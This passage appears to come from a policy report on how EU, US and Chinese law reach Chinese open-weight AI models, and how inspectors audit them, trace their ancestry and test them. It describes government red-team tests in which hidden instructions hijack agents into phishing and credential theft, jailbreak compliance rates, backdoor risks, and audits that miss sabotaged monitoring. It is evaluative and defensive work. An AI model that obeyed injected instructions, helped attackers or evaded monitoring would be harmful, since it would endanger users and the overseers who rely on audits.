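The act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, which gives officials a local contact. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

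Providers of open-source models need not write the usual technical documentation or appoint a representative if the licence lets everyone use, change and pass on the model, but they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Kimi K3's licence may not qualify in any case, because it sets special terms for large hosting companies. A spokesperson told The Stack that the Commission wanted to minimise the burden on "true open source models".

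Under European rules, a developer remains responsible for its model when somebody else builds it into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the European market, according to PPC Land. If it has, the Commission's guidelines make the company that brings the product to Europe responsible instead. A Chinese laboratory could therefore avoid the act's duties by excluding Europe in its licence, but its European customer would take them on. The customer would often be unable to meet them, since it did not train the model and may not know what data went into it.

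China regulates generative AI services offered to its own public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for any service that could influence public opinion. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules, so they do not need the developer's cooperation.

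Beijing is adding more technical tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark covering 31 risks, including data leaks and jailbreaks. An American buyer would want to know about some of these risks, but the Chinese assessment covers a service as the provider runs it in China. An American firm that downloads the weights runs them without the provider's filters, so a Chinese approval is poor evidence about the firm's own system.

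### Alibaba, Z.ai and a stranger

Alibaba comfortably passes the American revenue test, because the laws count the whole group's sales and it is one of the world's largest online retailers. What matters is whether any of its models has passed 10^26 operations. Outsiders can usually only estimate this. A common rule of thumb multiplies three numbers: six, the number of weights that the model uses for each fragment of text, and the number of fragments in its training data. An invented but realistic model might use 40 billion weights at a time and train on 30 trillion fragments:

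6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

Training this model took about one-fourteenth of the computing needed to bring it under the American laws. That is 72 times the EU's lower threshold and just below its threshold for systemic risk, which the model could pass with some further training. New York would therefore exempt a model that the EU regulates. Efficient designs widen the gap, because a model that uses only part of its weights at a time needs less computing to reach a given ability.

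If Alibaba trained a model above 10^26 operations, New York's scope clause would probably cover it. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which describes publishing weights well. A download by a company in Manhattan would be enough to meet the clause. California's law has no such clause, so a court there would first have to decide whether it had authority over a company based in Hangzhou. The answer would depend on how much business Alibaba does in the state.

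Proving the computing total would be even harder, because the records are in China and the prosecutor would need them to show that the law applies. California's legislators saw this difficulty and told a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, aiming for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which is about a fifth of the American threshold. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will reach $420 million in 2027, still below the threshold, and $840 million in 2028. Because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, Z.ai would become a large frontier developer in 2029 at the earliest, and only if one of its models had passed 10^26 operations.

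Z.ai's low revenue is a poor measure of the risk from its models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and the company's market value had risen to about $65 billion by July. The person who attacked the South Korean banks used GLM-5.3, the successor to that model. A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, which is a sensible aim, but a company that gives its best product away can have many users and little income. New York's original test, which counted money spent on computing, would have worked better for such companies. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

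EU law could apply to Z.ai regardless of the company's revenue. If GLM-5.2 took more than 10^25 operations to train, the open-source exemption would not apply. The maximum fine of €15 million would be more than a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

The American laws do not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and uploads the result under a made-up name. They apply to frontier developers, who must themselves have used more than 10^26 computing operations. California came closer to covering altered models in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. That bill would have applied to anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but nearly every hobbyist would have fallen below that threshold.

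In Europe, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The provider's duties then cover only the modification, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. For the invented model above, a third is 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Eight good AI chips running for a day perform roughly 3 × 10^20, which is enough for many kinds of retraining but only about 1/8,000 of the threshold. The rule spares thousands of firms that adapt a model for ordinary purposes, but the amount of computing alone does not distinguish them from the stranger.

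Lower thresholds would not solve this, because a regulator cannot fine an uploader known only by a made-up name. The regulator would need the platform to identify the uploader or remove the file, and none of the three state laws requires platforms to do either.

These cases suggest that coverage under the American laws is low. The think tank Brookings estimated that five to eight companies fall under SB 53 and named five, all American. The estimate is rough, and the same article claims that no existing model meets the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with any company being covered. But the five names are plausible, because the laws were written for the largest American laboratories.

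### When a foreign developer ignores the law

Governments usually fine companies that ignore a law. Under New York's law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement about its ownership and contacts. The stated penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, even though the rule reads like a condition for entering the market. Alibaba could pay that indefinitely, and the larger fines, up to $3 million for each repeated violation, would also be a minor expense for it.

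Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States, so an American court would have assets to seize. To collect a fine from a developer with no American assets, the government would need help from a foreign court, and courts rarely enforce another country's fines. European fines are large enough to matter to a company of any size, but they are just as hard to collect when the developer has no property in Europe.

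Regulators can put pressure on a domestic company instead. New York's filing provision begins "If any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model". Read literally, that could include an American host running a Chinese model whose developer never filed. A narrower reading that excludes such hosts is more likely, because the duty to file belongs to the developer and the law never defines a "large frontier model". The state's financial services department, which can issue rules under the act, could try to make hosts responsible, but a court might well decide that only the legislature can extend the duty.

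Governments that ordered DeepSeek removed from official devices also acted indirectly, since those orders bind the officials who hold the devices. China can block foreign services in a similar way, through network operators inside the country. This method is effective against hosted services but much less effective against weights that people have already copied.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help by downloading the model from Hugging Face and running it on its own cloud servers. But Z.ai has no obligation to act on the results. If a foreign company runs a closed model on its own servers, the regulator would have only black-box access unless the company cooperates.

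No regulator is publicly known to have forced a Chinese developer to submit to an audit under any of these laws. This is weak evidence about whether one could, because New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, the federal review is voluntary, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. California has had the longest time to act, almost a year, but it keeps incident reports confidential, so a developer could have filed one without the public knowing. A safety framework would be visible, because the law requires the developer to publish it on its website.

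American companies that use Chinese models are much easier for the law to reach than the models' developers. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere are all under the jurisdiction of American courts, but none of the three state laws requires them to test a model before giving it their customers' data.

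## What inspectors need access to

If a law required the hotel chain to have its Qwen-based booking agent inspected, the inspector could start sending the agent test messages immediately. To learn who can read the guests' messages or what Alibaba trained the model on, the inspector would need other kinds of access, and the hotel chain could grant only some of them.

### From queries to staff interviews

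Sending queries is the cheapest form of inspection, and it works well for finding exploitable weaknesses. The inspector can write 500 guest complaints that contain hidden instructions and count how often the agent follows them. Queries can also reveal a political slant and some dangerous capabilities. They reveal almost nothing about data exposure, because the agent gives the same answer whether its host deletes a guest's message or forwards it to a government.

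Most commercial services put filters around the model that can block a dangerous question before the model receives it. An inspector who tests only the public version may therefore conclude that a model cannot write attack software when it can. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators get closer to the upper limit of a model's abilities by switching off the filters and querying a version that does not refuse. This access is mainly useful for assessing misuse. To assess agent hijacking, the inspector also needs the system exactly as users encounter it, since the filters may stop attacks that would succeed against the model alone.

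With grey-box access, the inspector also sees part of the model's internal computations, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. The inspector can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular answer is, even if it is too rare to show up in testing. For example, an agent that reveals a certain password once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of revealing it in 1,000 tests. White-box access also lets the inspector retrain the model to measure how easily a user could remove its refusals. White-box access is relevant to hidden behaviour, exploitable weakness and misuse, but it is harder to say whether it is enough to find a backdoor.

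Inspectors with access to the training data could find out whether somebody had planted examples that teach a model to write insecure code for federal agencies, or had fed it one-sided accounts of Taiwan. They could also learn whether a developer had reused its customers' prompts. Nobody can read trillions of fragments of text, so inspectors would have to search for something specific and could easily search for the wrong thing.

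Training records include the logs of each training run, the developer's internal test results and accounts of how it used its computers. They show which earlier models a new one was built from and who changed it, which helps inspectors assess the risks of hidden behaviour and dependence. Interviews and written procedures are most useful for assessing data exposure. An engineer can explain who can open stored prompts and what the company does when officials ask for them, and the inspector can compare that answer with the written policy.

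An inspector worried about leaks can often ignore the weights and examine the host's servers and staff instead, but one who suspects sabotage needs access to nearly everything on the list.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for giving outsiders this kind of access. It defines an audit as a third party using confidential information to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. The plan covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

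They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct and still mislead. A developer may present a well-behaved flagship model to auditors while its staff use a riskier version. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI used only internally, so an audit of released products would have missed it. A company may also loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit, and the findings would then no longer describe the system customers use.

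An audit's reliability depends on what the auditor had to accept without checking, and the proposal divides audits into four levels on that basis.

| Assurance | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What auditors may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
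| Moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | All weights and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

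Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered high assurance very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

That timetable is a problem for anyone who hopes to use audits against foreign sabotage. At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That assumption is tolerable for a careless startup, but people who fear a backdoor in a Chinese model fear deliberate deception. Only the two upper levels address such deception, and the highest is modelled on arms-control verification, which both governments have to accept.

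The proposal also centres on closed-weight models. Much of it consists of ways to give auditors access to a model, and open weights already provide some of that access. Once anyone can download a model, the restraints its developer can put on it and the procedures worth checking are also different. The plan excludes companies that only deploy other developers' models. Brundage and colleagues say an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if somebody had already audited the underlying model. This is right for hidden behaviour but too strict for data exposure, because an inspector can establish where Airbnb's servers are without knowing how Alibaba trained Qwen.

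Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would gain work from the paper's recommendations. That is a reason to look closely at how much assurance the money would buy, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Charnock and colleagues focus on one part of an audit, testing for dangerous capabilities, and treat time and information as forms of access. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With more than 20 working days, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix their own mistakes and rerun everything. They also need to know what the developer tested and how, or they may overlook the same problems the developer did.

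The EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access and comprehensive information might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the inspection's result.

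Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators more access. Evaluators with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design, those with an unrestricted version could use it for an attack, and those who work for several companies may carry knowledge between them. Developers can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, or software that lets evaluators ask certain questions about a model's internals without receiving the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried a more ambitious method, in which protected hardware keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

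### What a download leaves out

Most of these precautions are unnecessary for an open-weight model, because inspectors get white-box access by downloading it. When CAISI examined GLM-5.2, Z.ai could not set a deadline or watch the tests. By this measure, inspectors have better access to Qwen than most outside evaluators have to the leading American models.

The advantage covers only the model itself. The developer decides whether to publish the training data and usually keeps the training records and internal test results private. Its engineers have no duty to answer an American inspector's questions.

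Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of a model's history. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek has run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and used the results to train its R1 and V3 models. An inspector could use this as a lead but could not check it against DeepSeek's own records.

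If a company withholds records without a good reason, a financial auditor assumes the worst and says so in the report. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. Applied strictly, this rule would fail many open-weight models, including American ones, because few developers publish their full training data. A more workable rule would make the required records depend on how the model is used, so that a model with no training records could draft replies for a hotel but not write software for a power company.

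### How a Chinese base model can go unnoticed

Before asking for any of these records, an inspector has to know which model is inside the product. In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that an outside developer discovered this within hours. He routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer, found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", and advised the company to at least rename the ID.

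If Anysphere had done so, his method would have found nothing. Anysphere later confirmed that the base model was Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from Kimi. If so, Anysphere's own training used about three times as much computing as Kimi's. Under the EU's one-third rule, Anysphere would become the provider of its modifications, while Moonshot would still hold the records for the original model. The share of computing does not measure how much of Kimi's behaviour remains in the final model.

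A month later, two House committees opened their investigation with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that the committees requested information on the companies' use of Chinese models, their reasons for choosing them and their communications with the developers. The committees also asked the employees involved to attend a briefing in person.

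This amounted to an inspection of deployers, and it produced useful facts about how they use the models. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where one model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. An investigator who searched their accounts for payments to Alibaba would therefore have missed the models.

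The committees' inquiry also covered the models' data, training and possible distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). But Airbnb did not train Qwen and could hardly answer questions about these subjects. The House Homeland Security Committee lists its sources as the three American companies, classified briefings, AI developers, security executives, federal agencies and academics, and names no Chinese developer. Even with seven months and the authority of Congress, the committees learned most from the companies that had downloaded the models.

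A company's own description of its models can also mislead without being false. In a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb said that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". It is unclear whether "US-origin" refers to a model's publisher or to the source of the weights it was built from. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 Nemotron language models published by the American chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA discloses in its documentation that 27 of them started from Qwen weights and nine from the weights of Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Airbnb may not use any of these models, but a customer who judged by the publisher's name would call all 46 American.

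### Bills of materials and signatures

An AI bill of materials is meant to record the answers to such questions. Chang and colleagues suggest that it could list the base model and every later alteration, the main datasets, any models that generated training data or graded answers, and the licences. It could also list everyone who can still access or update the system after delivery, which is the most useful entry for assessing data exposure and dependence. For Airbnb's Qwen, that entry might list an American hosting company and not Alibaba.

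The House committees recommended a provenance standard alongside the bill of materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Such a standard would have required Anysphere to name Kimi if it covered finished products as well as published weights. Any such list is weak because the company writes it. An American firm that lies on a federal form takes a legal risk, but an honest firm can only pass on what its supplier disclosed, and that information often can't be traced past a foreign developer's website.

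Signed weights solve the narrower problem of detecting changes to a model after its release. The developer runs the weight file through a formula that produces a short code, then signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. A hospital can use this to confirm that its copy of Qwen is the file Alibaba released. The signature doesn't show how Alibaba trained the model, and it would still be valid if Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Once the hospital retrains the model on its own records, the original signature no longer matches, so the hospital has to sign the new version itself and note what it changed.

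### Testing a model's ancestry

If the paperwork is missing or false, an inspector can check the model itself for signs that it was derived from another. Cisco, the American networking company, has released a free tool that compares two models' designs, tokenizers (which cut text into fragments) and weights. The weights are the most informative, because models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral share many design features. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a file describing the design whether a developer copied the weights or trained its own.

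In a trial covered by Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), Cisco's tool misclassified 4 of 111 pairs of models. That is accurate enough to help an inspector decide where to look, but a poor basis for penalties. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 products descend from a Chinese model, and that a test misses 4% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. It would flag 48 products correctly and 38 wrongly, so 44% of the flagged products would not descend from a Chinese model. The inspector also has to be able to download the model's weights, which Anysphere's customers did not have.

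Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco and the startup VAIL, tried two methods on the Nemotron models. VAIL's method compares how models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers took the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159 and counted the Qwen models among them. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue. On average, they made up 28.1% of the 100 most similar models for Nemotron models that started from Qwen weights, and 3.9% for those that started from Llama. Cisco's method, which compares weights, put the two groups in the same order.

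The two groups of models overlap considerably, which the averages don't show. The share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 0% to 54% among models that started from Qwen weights, and from 1% to 38% among those NVIDIA trained from its own weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may explain some of the resemblance, but the study cannot separate this from other causes. It was designed to detect a pattern across families, and according to the study, similarity alone does not prove descent.

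Identifying a model's base is harder when the inspector can only query the model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) covers the case where a base model's owner has full access to that model but can reach the suspected derivative only through a cloud service. The usual approach is to find questions that a model and its descendants answer in a characteristic way. *Stemma* (2026) explains that this can fail because a new prompt template, different settings or further training may change those answers. Anysphere had trained its model heavily and controlled how customers reached it, so it could have made all three changes without trying to hide anything.

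Researchers also struggle to measure how accurate these tests are, because nobody has a reliable family tree of published models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) had to assemble one from several clues, including similar weights, so a test that looks for similar weights will naturally do well against it. One of its benchmarks used models with fewer than one billion weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) covers the more realistic case of a model with a parent and a grandparent, but its models have fewer than three billion weights. Leading Chinese models are hundreds of times larger.

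Even a perfect ancestry test would show only where a flaw might have come from, so the inspector would still have to test whether the descendant model has it.

### Who does the inspecting

A private auditor's obvious source of income is the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on staff who move between an auditor and a company it has audited. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. For audits at high assurance and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. These safeguards are sensible, but only a handful of organisations can currently do the work, and a rule that excludes everyone with ties to the large laboratories might exclude most people who understand their models.

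One audit may also need specialists in language models, network security and biological weapons, and few organisations employ all three. The proposal lets a lead auditor hire subcontractors. It adds an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

Auditors of foreign models may also need security clearances. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so part of the government's case against Chinese models is not public. Auditors may not know what to look for unless they see this material. Seeing it would help them run better tests, but they might then be unable to explain publicly why a model failed. Brundage and colleagues expect clearances to matter mainly at the highest level, but for Chinese models they could be necessary at much lower levels.

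Sharing inspections would save money. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 to run each one. At the prices in the table above, a separate limited-assurance audit for each would cost a total of $7.5 million to $15 million. Those prices are rough guesses for audits of large developers, and a deployer's audit could be much simpler. Still, it makes little sense for thousands of companies to pay separately for tests of the same Qwen file. CAISI could test the file once and publish the result, and each company would then need an inspector only for its own servers, settings and permissions.

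The law also has to protect auditors, because attacking a system to test it can look like a crime or a breach of contract. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice, while those who leak confidential material would face contractual and professional penalties. They oppose total protection because it could leave nobody responsible for harm. If an auditor carelessly passes a model and a hospital relies on the certificate, the hospital should be able to sue the auditor.

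For now, auditors' contracts with developers determine how much they may publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

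Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation a wide view of the company. OpenAI's brings in four, whose different specialities may catch different problems, but an agreed scope makes it easier to miss problems that none of them covers. METR takes part in both arrangements, so it can compare the two companies, but a mistake in its methods could affect its work at both. Both arrangements are weaker than bank examination because a bank, unlike these companies, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

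Redaction has already limited what the public can learn. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its conclusion and complain about the redactions, which many evaluators can't do, but readers still have to take the estimate largely on trust. The Illinois audit law also allows redactions.

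## What government tests of Chinese models have found

CAISI can publish results on Chinese open-weight models without the developers' agreement, whereas METR has to agree with OpenAI and Anthropic on what it may publish about them. Since September 2025, CAISI has published results on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, in one case jointly with Britain's AISI, which also publishes its own results. These results are the best public evidence on the third premise, that tests find a flaw if there is one, at least for flaws that nobody has tried to hide.

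### Testing without the developer

CAISI described its procedure most fully in its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran a compressed version, which stores each number less precisely, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for mathematics questions, a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Without the prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

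A badly installed model can therefore perform poorly through no fault of its developer. To check for this, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, and reproduced Z.ai's scores. The match makes a major installation error unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against errors that would affect only how the model refuses requests.

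CAISI then measures what the model can do, how easily attackers can hijack it and what it refuses. It combines the capability scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task on a single scale:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))**

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated its ability at 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. The models' relative performance varied widely by test, though. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one mathematics competition, scoring 97% against 92%, but lost to it on a set of hacking puzzles, scoring an estimated 32% against 46%.

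The evaluation of V4 Pro also shows why buyers should not rely on a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's results put the model roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two with private questions. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. On the public science questions, the two models' scores were one point apart.

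Private tests are harder to game than published ones, whose questions developers can train on deliberately or by accident, but they are also harder for outsiders to check. CAISI reduced one source of suspicion by committing to a list of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made a Chinese model look bad.

### Hijacking

In CAISI's hijacking test, a model works as an agent in a simulated office, with access to invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide an attacker's instructions in this material and record whether the agent carries them out.

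The best-known result comes from the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, summarized in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

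A buyer cannot work out from a ratio alone how often either kind of agent fails. If American agents followed one hidden instruction in 1,000, a DeepSeek agent would follow 12 in 1,000, and a company might accept that for drafting replies. If American agents followed one in 20, a DeepSeek agent would follow 12 in 20 and would be too risky to connect to customer records.

GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later, when none of CAISI's attacks hijacked it. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks across 12 combinations of four attacker goals and three places to hide the attack. For each model and combination, it picked the attack that had worked best in a practice round and measured it on fresh scenarios. A real attacker would also keep what works, so this is a more demanding test than running through a fixed list.

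But a developer can train a model to resist well-known attacks, so CAISI also used software that invents new attacks and refines them against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these better than the other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones. This ranking is fairly uncertain because the second test covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the attack. Still, the first result alone would have led a buyer to think GLM-5.2 safer than it is.

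CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure.

In the contest, attacks that worked on the robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An auditor who tests models with attacks collected from weaker ones may therefore pass almost every model.

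### Refusals

The DeepSeek evaluation also measured how often models comply with plainly malicious requests. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. Unlike the hijacking ratio, these figures are absolute rates, and the gap is far too large for the choice of questions to explain.

GLM-5.2 again looked better at first. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly criminal purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on every model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even under the jailbreak that worked best against it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

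CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It never refused, probably because nothing in the tasks indicated a crime. Security professionals also build exploits, to show that a flaw needs repair, so a model cannot easily distinguish their requests from an attacker's. An auditor who asked only the 30 openly criminal questions would have concluded that GLM-5.2 does not help attackers.

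In the GLM-5.2 report's refusal and hijacking tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters switched on, while the Chinese models had no added filters. This matches what customers get when they rent Opus from Anthropic or run GLM on their own servers. However, it is not a fair comparison of how well the companies trained their models, because a request blocked by Anthropic's filter counts in Anthropic's favour. A company that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 would narrow the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

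### Attack skills

Both institutes use ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, to measure how much a model could help a capable attacker. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and the final step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

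*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of cyber capabilities and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, two weeks earlier, had given that model a slightly lower score, so small differences on this test mean little.

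Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the final step, on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, this result suggests that Kimi K3's true success rate is below about 7%.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, it would have collected few about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those questions. But a simple lack of training on exploits would also fit the result, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

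The institutes also tested K3 on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. This one has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

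The institutes described K3 as "significantly below" the American frontier, which ranks it against other models but does not show that it is safe. Whoever attacked the South Korean banks had help from two Chinese models and evidently did not need the world's best model for every step.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with Claude Mythos 5, an American model that had led the field a few months earlier. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) reported results for both models on three new cyber ranges. On a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). On a harder version of that network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range,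 although two newer OpenAI models had.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the test supports calling the two models comparable but not calling one better. The networks were more realistic than a bare practice target. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that the small network had live antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. But nobody was defending it, and AISI cautioned that the results do not necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended organisation.

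AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and the Chinese model K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it. An ordinary Anthropic customer would therefore get much less help from Mythos 5 than AISI did, while an ordinary user of K3.1 Pro would get about as much. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

The American institute, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, used different tests and both judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be close to those of Opus 4.6. AISI used 70 short tasks of its own (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). The two institutes cooperate closely, so their findings are not fully independent, but their agreement makes an error by one of them less likely. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

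### The dispute over the DeepSeek report

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI itself called the results preliminary, said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and did not claim that any model was better overall, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

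Hartford (2025), in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political hit piece. He makes "uncensored" models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

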